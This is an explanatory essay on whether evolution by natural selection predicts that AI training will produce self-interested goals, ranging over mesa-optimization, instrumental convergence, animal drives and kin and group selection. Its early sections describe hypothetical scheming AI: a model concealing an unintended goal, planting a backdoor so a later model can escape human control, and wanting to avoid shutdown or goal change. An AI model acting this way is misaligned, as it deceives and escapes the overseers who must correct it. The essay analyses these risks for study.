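# Does evolution show that AI training will produce self-interested goals?

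## The comparison between evolution and AI training, and the kinds of goals in question

Writers on AI safety often compare AI training with evolution by natural selection. Both processes keep whatever does well by some measure, and nobody writes the resulting goals by hand. Biologists can already study the animals that billions of years of evolution have produced, which avoid death, seek pleasure, and in some species risk their lives for relatives or for a group. Researchers know much less about the goals of AI systems, so the animal record is an attractive source of predictions. How good those predictions are depends on how closely the two processes resemble each other and on which kind of goal is being predicted.

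### Selection and training

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ in traits that they pass on to their offspring. Variants that leave more offspring make up a larger share of the next generation, and after many generations most of the population descends from them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a model small enough to show this in a few lines. Each individual takes action *a* with an inherited probability *f*, and otherwise takes action *b*. With probability *p* the environment rewards *a*, and everyone who chose it has *m* offspring while the rest have none. With probability 1 − *p* the same happens for *b*. The expected growth of a lineage per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

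log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* = *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.7. An individual bent on having the most offspring on average would always choose *a*, but a lineage of such individuals dies out the first time the environment rewards *b*. A lineage that splits 70 to 30 carries on. Nobody in this model wants the lineage to grow, or wants anything at all. The 70–30 behaviour becomes common because lineages that behave otherwise fall behind.

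Counting an organism's own offspring leaves something out, since a gene also spreads when its carrier helps relatives who carry copies of it. Biologists therefore speak of inclusive fitness, an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives, with close relatives counting for more. (Hamilton's rule, the condition under which costly help to a relative spreads, rests on this idea.)

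Training works on a different sort of object, a neural network, which is a web of simple computing units. What a modern AI model does depends on the strengths of the connections between these units, which are numbers called weights. Developers start with a network that performs badly and improve its weights by gradient descent. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains this method with a ball on a hillside in the dark. The ball's position stands for the current weights, and its height stands for the size of the network's errors. If the ball is repeatedly allowed to roll a little and then stopped, it will end up at the bottom of some valley, though perhaps not the deepest one. At every step, each weight θ changes to θ − ε ∂J/∂θ, where J measures the error and ε is a small number that sets the length of the step.

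The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, gradient descent improves the network's predictions of what comes next in a very large body of text. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any particular task. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions, receives a score for them (the reward), and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can come from human judgments or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

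Discussing a model's goals also requires the term "episode". *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards, defines an episode as the period after an action in which its results can affect the updates the model receives. If a training run lasts from the start of January to the end of June, no episode in it can be longer than six months, because no update can respond to anything that happens after the run. Most episodes are far shorter, though it can be hard to establish where one ends in practice.

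In the usual comparison, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, the training score to inclusive fitness, and the model's goals to an organism's drives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) supplied the vocabulary that many later writers use. It calls evolution a "base optimizer", a search process with its own measure of success, and brains "mesa-optimizers", products of the search that pursue objectives of their own. The two objectives can differ, and people who use their intelligence to get what they want can do very badly by the standard of inclusive fitness. Such people want a proxy for fitness, something that went along with it while selection was at work but is not the same thing. The paper also observes that plants are not trying to achieve anything, although selection shaped them just as thoroughly. Likewise, a high training score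 does not by itself prove that a model has goals.

Proxy goals can concern outcomes far beyond any that influenced selection or training. Carlsmith points out that evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected for or against effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about effects on that scale. His parallel for AI is a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model might develop the goal of getting coins within the ten minutes, or of getting coins for all time. As long as both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, they receive the same reward.

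Some writers apply natural selection to whole AI systems instead of to the training of a single network. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers rival AI systems, some of which people copy while others fade into obscurity. Lo and Zhao consider systems that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. A whole system that spreads or disappears in these ways is more like an animal than a single network under gradient descent is.

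### Goals about oneself and goals about the world

The word "drive" covers several kinds of wanting, and arguments from evolution go wrong when they slide from one to another.

| Kind of goal | Definition | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding (indexical) goal | A goal whose content refers to its holder | A runner wants to win the race herself | A model wants to receive reward |
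| Impersonal goal | A goal about the state of the world that would be met equally well whoever brought it about | A donor wants malaria gone | A model wants there to be as many paperclips as possible |
| Self-preservation drive | Wanting one's own continued existence for its own sake | An old man with no unfinished business wants to go on living | A model wants to keep running after its last task is done |
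| Group loyalty | Wanting a group one belongs to to do well for its own sake, whatever else the group wants | A citizen wants her country to win a war whose aims she does not know | A model wants AIs to hold power, whatever they would do with it |

Self-preservation is one kind of self-regarding goal. The same training could in principle produce either a self-regarding goal or an impersonal one. For example, a model trained on mathematics might end up with the goal of being the one who solves a problem, or with the goal that the problem be solved, whoever solves it. An observer could not tell these goals apart by watching the model work alone.

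The difference between self-regarding goals and other goals shows once there is a second agent. Two people who both want malaria gone want the same outcome, so they can work together without bargaining. Two politicians who each want to be president have, in a sense, the same goal, but it sets them against each other. Group loyalty is partly self-regarding, since "my country" refers to a different country for a soldier on the other side of the front. Such loyalty unites the members of a group and sets them against other groups.

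An agent may also want to survive merely as a means to another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that agents with a very wide range of final goals will have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. His first example is survival. An AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay has a reason to avoid being shut down halfway through, because it can finish the count if it is still running. If a faster machine were available and certain to finish the count, the AI would lose that reason to stay on, so it does not have a self-preservation drive in the table's sense. Bostrom notes that humans seem to value their survival for its own sake as well, but he thinks artificial agents need not.

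He also argues that keeping one's goals is in a sense more basic than keeping oneself. An agent that loses a goal will stop working towards it, so any agent with a goal has a reason to protect it from change. For humans the two usually go together, since a person has one body and cannot make a duplicate, but software can be copied. If a developer deletes a model whose goal is to make paperclips and replaces it with a better one that has the same goal, the goal survives even though the old model does not. If further training instead changes the model's goal to making staples, something survives, perhaps under the same name and on the same computers, but it no longer works towards making paperclips.

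Carlsmith gives a human version of this second case. An eccentric trillionaire offers a man a large prize for stacking bricks, and while the man stacks them, a machine alters his brain to make him better at it. He accepts because he plans to give the money away. If he comes out alive and rich but caring only about bricks, the deal has failed by the values that led him to accept it. A model in training is in roughly this position all the time, because each update changes its weights and could also change its goals.

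### An earlier model and a later one

These distinctions matter in practice in a case Carlsmith describes, where a developer trains three models in successive years. The first is somewhat above human level, but the developer's safeguards are good enough that it will never escape. It works under constant monitoring and further training, and assists with AI safety research. It also has a goal its developer did not intend, which is to make a certain data structure, X, and it could pursue this goal better with more freedom. The last model will be able to escape human control. The first has a chance to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness in code, that the last could use to get out. It can also conceal its own unintended goal, so that the developer gets no warning.

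Carlsmith uses the term "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. In 2023 he estimated a chance of about 25 percent that standard methods would produce a schemer, given a model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. On the best-known account, a schemer behaves well so that training won't change its goals. This does little for the earlier model, because it would preserve its goals only in a system that never gets out. Whether the earlier model has any reason to help depends on what it wants.

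In the first case, the earlier model has an impersonal goal, X, that the later model shares. The later model's escape would then advance X, so the earlier model can plant the backdoor without any agreement or reward, even if it will be deleted the next day. Carlsmith finds this one of the more worrying possibilities, because models with similar designs and training data may well have goals much closer to each other's than to any human's. He also sees a reason for doubt, since differences in training might make models' goals differ more than people's do.

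If the later model has different goals, the earlier one needs a deal with it, which is hard to make because the later model may not exist yet and, once free, could keep everything for itself. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that sufficiently capable AIs could make such deals by predicting each other's reasoning. The earlier model helps only if it predicts that it will be repaid, and the later one repays because it understands that the help depended on this. Carlsmith doubts that systems only somewhat above human level could easily do this.

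If a model wants its own survival and regards the later model as a separate being, planting the backdoor risks discovery and gains it nothing, unless the escaped model would come back to rescue it. It might do better to report the weakness and ask its developer to guarantee its preservation. But a model that counted its successors as later stages of itself would want the escape to succeed, even if the successor cared about staples and not about X.

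A model loyal to AIs as a group would help a later model because the later model is an AI. It would not need to share a goal with the later model, be repaid, or survive to see the result. A developer who feared that models would cooperate over a shared goal could try to give successive models different goals, and one who feared a survival drive could promise not to delete any models. Neither measure would affect the loyal model's motive.

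### Tribes, future selves and the risk of anthropomorphism

Carlsmith first notes that much of the case for expecting schemers rests on the claim that a great many different goals would make scheming worthwhile, so training could lead to it in many ways. Explaining scheming by loyalty to AIs, or by attachment to "my" survival whatever "I" come to want, loses this advantage because it requires the model to have one quite specific goal. Such an explanation therefore needs a separate reason to expect that goal.

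He looks for support in human behaviour. People form tribes and alliances based on very broad similarities, sometimes with little regard for what the tribe stands for, and perhaps AIs will too. People also work to benefit their future selves while knowing that their goals will change somewhat, although few would do so for a future self who had become a murderer. He adds two considerations that rely less on human behaviour. The first is that AIs might arrive at a moral view on which liberating AIs is good in itself. The second is that a model that has to pursue a task while updates change its weights may learn to cooperate with later versions of itself, and this habit could extend to versions with different goals. However, training would have encouraged such cooperation only within the episode, and a schemer would need it to extend beyond the episode.

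Carlsmith finds all this speculative, and thinks that strong conclusions from the human case run a "serious risk of anthropomorphism" without some account of why the same causes would operate in AIs. He allows that a very specific motive becomes less surprising if gradient descent actively pushes a model towards whatever motive would make it play along in training. Even then, loyalty to AIs would be only one candidate, since a model might equally play along because it wanted its designers to get a raise.

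Bostrom illustrates this mistake with an example from Yudkowsky, the covers of pulp science fiction magazines on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the beholder's mind and how that mind came about. A giant insect with a different evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. Somebody who expects AIs to be tribal because tribalism feels natural is making the same error. Yet Bostrom would not be surprised if aliens cared about food, injury and their offspring, or if members of a social species were loyal to their group. Aliens would also be products of natural selection, so the cause of these traits would be present even if they bore little resemblance to humans.

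Bostrom says that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things. His claim is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones training will produce. He was also writing before today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and might absorb human attitudes from it without repeating the history that produced those attitudes. By Carlsmith's condition, human self-preservation and loyalty are evidence about AI to the extent that something in training has the effect that selection had on our ancestors, or passes on the result. To find out whether anything does, we need to know what selection favored when each drive appeared.

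## How selection produced drives for survival and pleasure

Natural selection favors eating only insofar as it helps spread the eater's genes. Animals want to eat regardless, and only some humans have any notion of a gene. Several economists have asked why selection did not produce animals that want descendants and treat food, safety and sex only as means to having them. They attribute this to limits on what an individual animal can know.

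### Why animals do not simply want offspring

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, treats evolution and the individual as a principal and an agent, the terms economists use for the owner of a firm and its manager. The owner wants profit but sees little of the daily business, so she rewards certain results and leaves the decisions to the manager. Selection doesn't want or see anything, but the comparison works because an animal inherits tastes that served its ancestors over thousands of generations and can find out for itself where the berries are this week. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give the example of a balanced diet. An individual has too little experience to learn how variety in its diet affects its fitness, but if it inherits a liking for variety, it only needs to know where to forage.

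Robson argues that an animal could not inherit a desire for offspring alone and learn the rest by trial and error, because no individual has enough offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino show this with two options. Option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, for an average of 5/3. Option B reverses these probabilities and averages 4/3. Suppose an animal tries each option once, then commits to whichever gave more offspring, choosing at random after a tie. A beats B in the trial with probability 4/9, and they tie with probability 4/9, so the animal commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. It therefore commits to the worse option one time in three, while an animal with an inborn liking for A always chooses A. Counting only offspring born after the commitment, animals that experiment average 14/9 each and animals with the inborn liking average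 15/9. If the two types start out equally common, those with the inborn liking outnumber the experimenters by about two to one after ten generations.

Robson compares such likings to the scores in a chess program. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could not follow most lines of play to the end of the game, so it rated positions partly by the pieces left on the board. Pieces matter only because they help to win, but a program that cannot calculate that far ahead plays better if it scores them. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson proves more generally that an animal can adapt quickly to gambles it has never met if it values each outcome by the rate of offspring it tends to bring. The animal can do this with a simple rule that involves no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that chooses correctly in every such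 gamble must behave as if it contained those values.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, work out how strong a liking should be. In their model an animal can eat or refuse. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it refuses, with probability *q*. It has only rough signals of both, from which it forms an estimate, δ, of the difference *p* − *q*. Let success be worth 1 to the animal, and let *y* be whatever extra it gets from the act of eating. It then eats whenever δ + *y* is greater than zero, and selection favours the *y* for which

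E[*p* − *q* | δ = −*y*] = 0.

This means that when the animal finds eating and refusing equally attractive, the two should on average be equally good for it. If its estimates are already right at that point, the best *y* is zero. Such an animal would eat because it understood what eating does for survival, and would not need a taste for food to make up for errors in its estimates.

In one example, the animal judges *p* perfectly, and *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Refusing therefore looks safer on average than it is, and the best taste for eating, *y*, is 1/3. The animal succeeds half the time with no taste for eating, about 52.5 percent of the time with the best taste, and 55.6 percent of the time with perfect knowledge. The taste therefore closes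 nearly half the gap between ignorance and perfect knowledge. A taste can help even when the animal's beliefs are unbiased. In another example, the animal is right on average about both options, but a slight distaste for eating still helps because the animal tends to be wrong in the close cases.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection adjusts likings instead of improving beliefs because likings are far easier to adjust. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever group does better, however complicated the chemistry. Evolving an inborn understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take trial and error over vastly more possible brains. Their model therefore assumes that an animal interprets all its signals by a single rule, however reliable each signal is. They admit that this is too strict, but think real animals face a milder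 version of the same limit.

The model also predicts where urges should be strongest. If an animal's judgment is a poor guide to what is good for it, the best *y* is large and the urge will override almost any belief. People can decide not to blink, but only for a few seconds, and someone who has swallowed water the wrong way will find it very hard not to cough, even at a dinner party. The model also explains why temptation depends on what is in view. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but little about the chance of famine next year. He does best if his beliefs can keep him at home, but it is unpleasant for him to leave a steak uneaten once it is in front of him.

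The philosopher and economist Jack Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that taking them seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Much of that research is about specialised mental mechanisms and quick rules of thumb. The objection most weakens the idea that an animal weighs everything on a single scale. It doesn't undermine the argument about offspring, since a specialised mechanism for feeding also spares the animal from having to learn from how its few offspring fare.

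### Contraception

According to Samuelson and Swinkels, random mutation can easily make sexual urges stronger or weaker. It would be much harder for mutation to produce an animal that knew that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 percent of the time, and that the figure varies with the partner's age and health. For most of human history the urge was enough, because people who had sex usually had children sooner or later. Contraception now lets couples satisfy the urge without having children.

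The couple use contraception because they know how sex leads to children, so they are not mistaken in the way a moth circling a lamp is. People can learn what a desire did for their ancestors' genes and still have it. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point to a broader case, the fall in birth rates as incomes rose. People in richer societies readily give up expected offspring for other things. In their model, one set of values that produces the fittest choices combines the value of offspring with a separate value for each action, so an individual will trade some expected offspring for food. Those choices are fittest in the conditions that produced the values, but when conditions change, the same values can lead to less fit choices. The philosopher David Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, mentions artificial sweeteners, which activate taste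 receptors that evolved to respond to digestible sugar.

Contraception, now a standard example in arguments about AI, shows that a proxy for reproduction, such as sexual desire, can fail when conditions change faster than selection can respond. Reliable contraception has existed for only a few generations, too short a time for selection to have had much effect. If people who want children for their own sake leave more descendants and pass that desire on, it will become more common. The example doesn't show that the proxy was a poor guide before contraception. Even now, most human drives serve their old purposes tolerably well, including those that lead people to eat enough to live and to keep away from cliffs.

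### One survival instinct or several circuits

Selection favours survival long enough to reproduce. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2012) describes separate circuits in mammals for defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction, rather than a single survival instinct. Each responds to its own triggers. In rodents, signals from the smell of a predator travel from a scent organ in the nose to the amygdala, then through the hypothalamus to a part of the midbrain that helps to control defensive behaviour. A loud noise reaches the brain by another route, and LeDoux doubts that even defence is a single circuit.

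He also finds no circuit for pleasure in general. When researchers take an animal's behaviour as a sign of pleasure, he attributes it to the particular circuits for feeding, drinking, warmth or mating. Aggression is similarly divided, since an animal may fight to protect itself, win a mate or kill prey. Even hunger has more than one part. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* reports that one group of cells in the hypothalamus tracks the body's need for food and another tracks the motivation to eat.

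An animal with several circuits must still decide between them, for example when the only food lies near a predator. *Balancing acts*, a review of research on the lateral hypothalamus, notes that scientists have studied the brain's circuits for feeding, anxiety and social behaviour extensively but know far less about how the brain coordinates them. The lateral hypothalamus may help coordinate them, since it receives signals about all three. Spurrett argues that animals with many needs benefit from ranking their options by expected value, but that none does so completely or consistently. A hungry rat can use such a ranking to decide whether to risk the open floor without wanting anything beyond food and safety.

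Two disputes over LeDoux's proposal concern what to call the states that drive behaviour and whether animals feel them. Neither replaces his several circuits with a single survival instinct. In *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino rejects LeDoux's advice to keep words such as "fear" for conscious feelings, and would use them for the states that drive behaviour. A review of LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence* contrasts his view with that of another neuroscientist, Antonio Damasio, who thinks that feelings such as hunger, pain and pleasure help animals regulate their bodies. LeDoux thinks the circuits do this without feelings.

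LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, distinguishes danger, which every organism faces, from fear, which he regards as a product of thought. Bacteria have no nervous system, yet they move away from harmful chemicals. When experimenters show people a threatening picture too briefly for them to notice it, the amygdala responds and the body reacts, but the people report no fear. A climber stranded without food, by contrast, may be terrified of starving even with no predator nearby, because she understands her situation.

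A self-preservation drive requires some conception of one's own death. A rat can flee the smell of a fox, eat when hungry and seek warmth without any such conception. These behaviours keep it alive, and together they look like a wish to live. Many humans do have that wish. It may have grown out of the older drives once people could think about the future, or selection may have favoured it directly. The evidence from brain circuits doesn't settle which. In most animals, though, selection seems to have produced many narrow drives that together keep the animal alive.

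### Tests that act before death does

In the psychologist Donald T. Campbell's terms, these narrow drives act as vicarious selectors, internal tests that stand in for selection by the environment. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web's account of his theory, new variants arise blindly, with no foresight of what will work, and the environment eliminates the bad ones. Once a lineage has retained some knowledge this way, an organism can test new trials against that knowledge before they are exposed to the environment.

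Bitter taste is a good example. If deer could taste nothing, a poisonous leaf would kill the deer that ate it, and only the slow spread of some other habit would protect its descendants. A deer that can taste spits out the leaf instead of dying from it, and survives to try another. Garcia and Hankins, in a 1975 paper whose abstract appears on PsychTable's *Bitter Taste Aversion* page, report that humans, monkeys, other mammals and birds all reject strongly bitter substances. Oysters also avoid quinine, as does the single-celled stentor.

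Like any proxy, the test makes errors in both directions. Coffee is bitter but does little harm. Glendinning (1994) asked how closely bitterness tracks poison and how much the aversion harms animals with different diets, since a browsing animal that refused every bitter plant might go hungry. Some dangers trigger no test at all. A person can hold a strongly radioactive piece of metal without discomfort, because our ancestors never encountered such objects and evolved no sense for them. An animal that wanted to survive and knew what radiation does would drop the metal, but one with only vicarious selectors would keep holding it.

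### How these drives come to be about oneself

Humans appear to care about themselves more than about others. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, asks how a newborn's motives can single out one person when nobody's brain contains a detailed description of its owner at birth. It helps to notice that a bitter leaf tastes bitter only to the animal that has it in its mouth.

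Dai considers three ways to design a selfish agent. Its goals could depend directly on its own perceptions, so that it wants to have certain experiences. It could instead have fixed goals about the world that include a full description of itself, an option Dai rules out for humans. Or it could start out caring about everybody and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing, until it cares only about itself.

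Some commenters on Dai's post find this less mysterious. One points out that people are connected to their own nervous systems and feel only their own pains. Another compares the self to a file offset, a number that tells a program how far into a file to look. The same number leads to different data on a different computer. Similarly, a genome can build nerves that run from the skin to the brain and make their signals unpleasant, and in each body this produces an aversion to damage to that body. The genome needs little description of the self to do this. Identical twins, for example, have nearly the same genes, but when both are hungry and there is one piece of bread, each wants it for himself.

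Dai had already listed this explanation as the first of the three designs, and his reservation is about what it leads to. In one case from the discussion, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the two copies will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that copy will choose the two units, since both copies are its future. Afterwards, the copy feels only its own pleasure and takes the one unit. The egoist would therefore have reason to change its motives before being copied. Software can face this choice, but no animal ever has, so selection had no chance to favour a motive that handles it well.

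The wiring explains how a drive can be directed at one body, and a further argument explains why selection favoured such drives. To exclude family ties, one commenter imagines agents that each die in leaving a single descendant. They start with random rules for spending effort on their own survival or on that of others. After some generations, the commenter reasons, most survivors will be agents that help themselves, alongside a few small groups whose members help each other. These groups are fragile, because the death of one member leaves the rest with a worse strategy. The argument is a sketch without a calculation, and it omits relatives and repeated dealings, both of which can make helping others advantageous. But it identifies a condition for the wiring to spread, which is that the body that feels the pain must also carry the genes for feeling it.

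### Whether a parent wants only pleasure

The commenter who mentioned the plumbing finds it more mysterious that people care about pains they cannot feel. Parents plainly do something like this. A philosophical hedonist would say that a mother ultimately wants only her own pleasure and freedom from pain, and looks after her child because it makes her feel better. *Unto Others* (1998), by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, argues against this view.

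Sober and Wilson ask which kind of motive selection would favour in a species whose young need care. Suppose a child is in danger. A hedonistic parent must notice this, feel distress at it, and believe that helping the child is the best way to end the distress. Any of these steps can fail. She may be too tired to feel much, or may conclude that going out of earshot would work just as well. A parent who wants the child to be safe for its own sake only has to notice the danger and know how to help, so the direct desire is more reliable. They see no reason to think this desire would have been harder for selection to produce, since a brain that can have beliefs about a child's welfare could also have desires about it. They also see no reason to think it would use more energy. A parent with both motives would be more reliable still, and they conclude that selection probably gave humans ultimate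 desires of both kinds.

The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in *Evolution, Altruism and Cognitive Architecture* (2007). Sober and Wilson's hedonist is unreliable because she might stop believing that child care brings pleasure. Ordinary beliefs change with evidence, but psychologists also describe belief-like states that hardly respond to it. If selection had given parents an inborn, unshakeable belief that caring for their children would make them feel better, hedonists would look after their children as dependably as altruists would. So we cannot tell from the argument from reliability whether parents are hedonists.

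Stich's reply succeeds against the argument as Sober and Wilson state it, but it requires parents to hold a demanding belief. A parent must be certain that child care brings pleasure and that nothing else available would do as well, including drink and things her ancestors never met. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right that selection adjusts likings more easily than it builds in knowledge, a direct concern for the child looks simpler for selection to produce. That is a reason to favour Sober and Wilson's conclusion, but not a proof, because a hedonist could reply that selection adjusted how pleasant child care feels.

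On either view, a creature that reasons badly will not evolve to rely on open-minded calculation for something as important as child care. The advantage of a direct desire shrinks as reasoning improves, much as the best *y* in Samuelson and Swinkels' model falls to zero for an animal that makes no errors. Similarly, a poor reasoner needs to dislike pain and hunger for their own sake in order to survive, while a very good one could stay alive merely because its other goals required it.

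Even if parents want their children's welfare for its own sake, the desire is still partly self-regarding, as loyalty to "my country" is. A genome also cannot encode a description of the child any better than one of the parent, so the parent has to rely on cues, which can mislead. A reed-warbler feeds whatever hatches in its nest, which is sometimes a cuckoo. Spurrett describes how defences can evolve in response. For example, the bird might become more likely to throw out an egg if it has not yet laid any that season or has recently seen a cuckoo nearby.

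## How selection produced loyalty to kin and groups

A parent that feeds its young adds to its own descendants. It is harder to see how selection could produce a creature that has fewer offspring because it helps others. Worker ants and bees are the extreme case, since they mostly give up breeding and spend their lives raising a relative's offspring. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it leaves the actor with fewer offspring and another individual with more. This definition covers only effects, so an ant can be altruistic without wanting anything. An animal may also want others to do well, but selection can favour that desire only through the behaviour it causes.

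### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, state his rule as

*rb* > *c*.

*c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient. Roughly, *r* measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the gene if the helper carries it than if the helper doesn't. For full siblings, *r* is 1/2. A rare gene usually enters a family through only one parent, who passes it to each child with probability 1/2. A carrier's sister therefore has a 1/2 chance of carrying it too, while a non-carrier's sister almost never does.

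Suppose a gene leads its carrier to give up one offspring so that his brother can have three more. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than the one offspring he gives up, so the gene spreads. Only half of the brothers who receive this help carry the gene, but their extra offspring outnumber those the helpers give up. If the carrier did the same for a half-brother, *r* would be 0.25 and *rb* only 0.75, so the gene would become rarer.

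An animal doesn't need to understand kin selection to help its siblings. Fondness for whoever shared its nest is sufficient if nestmates are usually siblings and the fondness is roughly as strong as it needs to be. Like a parent's concern for its own young, this fondness is partly self-regarding.

### Groups with more altruists

People also risk their lives for tribes and countries in which most members are not close relatives. One old explanation is that groups of altruists do better than groups of selfish individuals and replace them. By the 1960s most biologists had rejected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the reason, which Richard Dawkins calls "subversion from within". A selfish member of an altruistic group receives the others' help without helping them, so it has more offspring than they do. Altruists then become a smaller and smaller part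 of the group, however well the group does.

Sober and Wilson constructed an example in which altruism spreads in spite of this. *The Evolution of Altruism* (Gildenhuys 2003) sets out their figures. There are two groups of 100, one with 20 altruists and one with 80. Each individual has a baseline of 10 offspring. Each altruist gives up 1 and provides a benefit of 5, divided equally among the other 99 members of its group. An altruist in the first group gets help from the 19 other altruists, so it has 10 − 1 + 5 × 19/99 = 9.96 offspring. A selfish member of the same group gets help from all 20 and gives up nothing, so it has 10 + 5 × 20/99 = 11.01.

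| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per selfish member | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

The altruists' share of the population falls within each group but rises overall, because most altruists live in the second group, which produces 240 more offspring than the first. On average, altruists have more altruists around them than selfish individuals do, so they have more offspring even though helping others reduces how many they have.

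An equation due to the geneticist George Price separates the two effects. Let *p* be the share of altruists in a group, *w* the average number of offspring per member of that group, and *W* the average over the whole population. The change in the overall share of altruists, *P*, is then

Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*)/*W* + E(*w* Δ*p*)/*W*.

The covariance is positive if groups with more altruists have more offspring per head, so this term measures selection between groups. The other term averages the changes inside the groups, giving more weight to groups that produce more offspring. In the example, *w* is 10.8 in one group and 13.2 in the other, and *W* is 12. Selection between groups adds 0.36/12, or 3 percentage points, and selection within groups subtracts 1.4, so the share of altruists rises from 50 to 51.6 percent.

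This rise doesn't last if the groups stay apart. Under the same rules, the second group makes up more and more of the population, and the overall share of altruists climbs to about 59 percent after eight generations. But the share of altruists within each group keeps falling. Eventually nearly everybody descends from the second group, so there is no longer much difference between groups for selection to act on, and the overall share falls towards zero.

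Altruism lasts only if the groups break up and their members form new ones while altruists are still ahead overall. The new groups must also differ in their share of altruists. If large groups formed at random, each would contain about 52 percent altruists, and selfish members would do better everywhere. Something must keep bringing altruists together, such as siblings settling near each other. Biologists call this assortment, the degree to which carriers of a trait meet other carriers more often than they would by chance.

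### Whether kin selection and group selection are rivals

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer for Sober and Wilson's groups, even though their members need not be related in the ordinary sense. On average, 67.7 percent of the other members of an altruist's group are altruists, compared with 32.3 percent for a selfish individual. The difference, 0.354, is *r* in this case. Multiplied by the benefit of 5, it gives 1.77, which is greater than the cost of 1, so altruism should spread. Altruists should have 1.77 − 1 = 0.77 more offspring than selfish individuals, which matches the gap in the last column of the table. That advantage accounts for the whole rise in altruists from 50 percent to 51.6 percent.

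For an example like this, kin selection and group selection are two ways of doing the same calculation, but people can still disagree about what causes the result. Sober and Wilson describe two opposed forces, one acting on groups and the other on individuals. Gildenhuys objects that they never use a value for the fitness of a group. They calculate everything from the offspring of the altruists and the selfish members in each group, and the groups leave no daughter groups because their members disperse. On his reading, there is only a gene that increases its carrier's offspring when the carrier is among other carriers and reduces them when it is not. Price's equation does contain an average output for each group, but Gildenhuys could reply that this is only the members' total output divided by their number.

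Predicting which drives will evolve does not depend on settling this, because both accounts require carriers of the trait to receive more of its benefits than others do. An older and narrower theory of group selection makes a separate claim: in nature, whole groups die out while others multiply, and this has shaped how animals behave. According to Muir and colleagues, this kind of selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related, few migrants move between them, and no survivors of a failed group breed elsewhere. Many biologists doubt that these conditions are common in the wild, but animal breeders can create them.

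### Breeding from whole cages of hens

Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can reduce a flock's total egg production, according to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (2023), because the hens that lay the most in a shared coop also tend to be the most vicious. They peck feathers out of their neighbours and sometimes kill and eat them. Breeding from such hens makes the next generation similarly vicious.

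The geneticist William Muir tried breeding from whole cages instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes the experiment, which began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. He put each cock's daughters together in a cage of nine and kept or rejected each family as a unit. For comparison, he housed an unselected line of about the same size in single-bird cages, where the hens could not attack each other.

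In the second generation, 68 percent of the selected line died within a year. By the sixth, annual deaths had fallen to 8.8 percent, about the same as the 9.1 percent among the unselected hens living alone. The average number of eggs per hen, counting those that died, rose from 91 to 237. Much of this increase came from hens living longer, an average of 348 days of the year instead of 169, but the survivors also laid more often. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. The unselected hens did not live in shared cages, so some of the change may reflect differences in conditions from year to year. But such differences can't easily explain so large a fall in deaths, and when Muir and his colleagues selected birds individually from the same original stock, survival in shared cages got worse.

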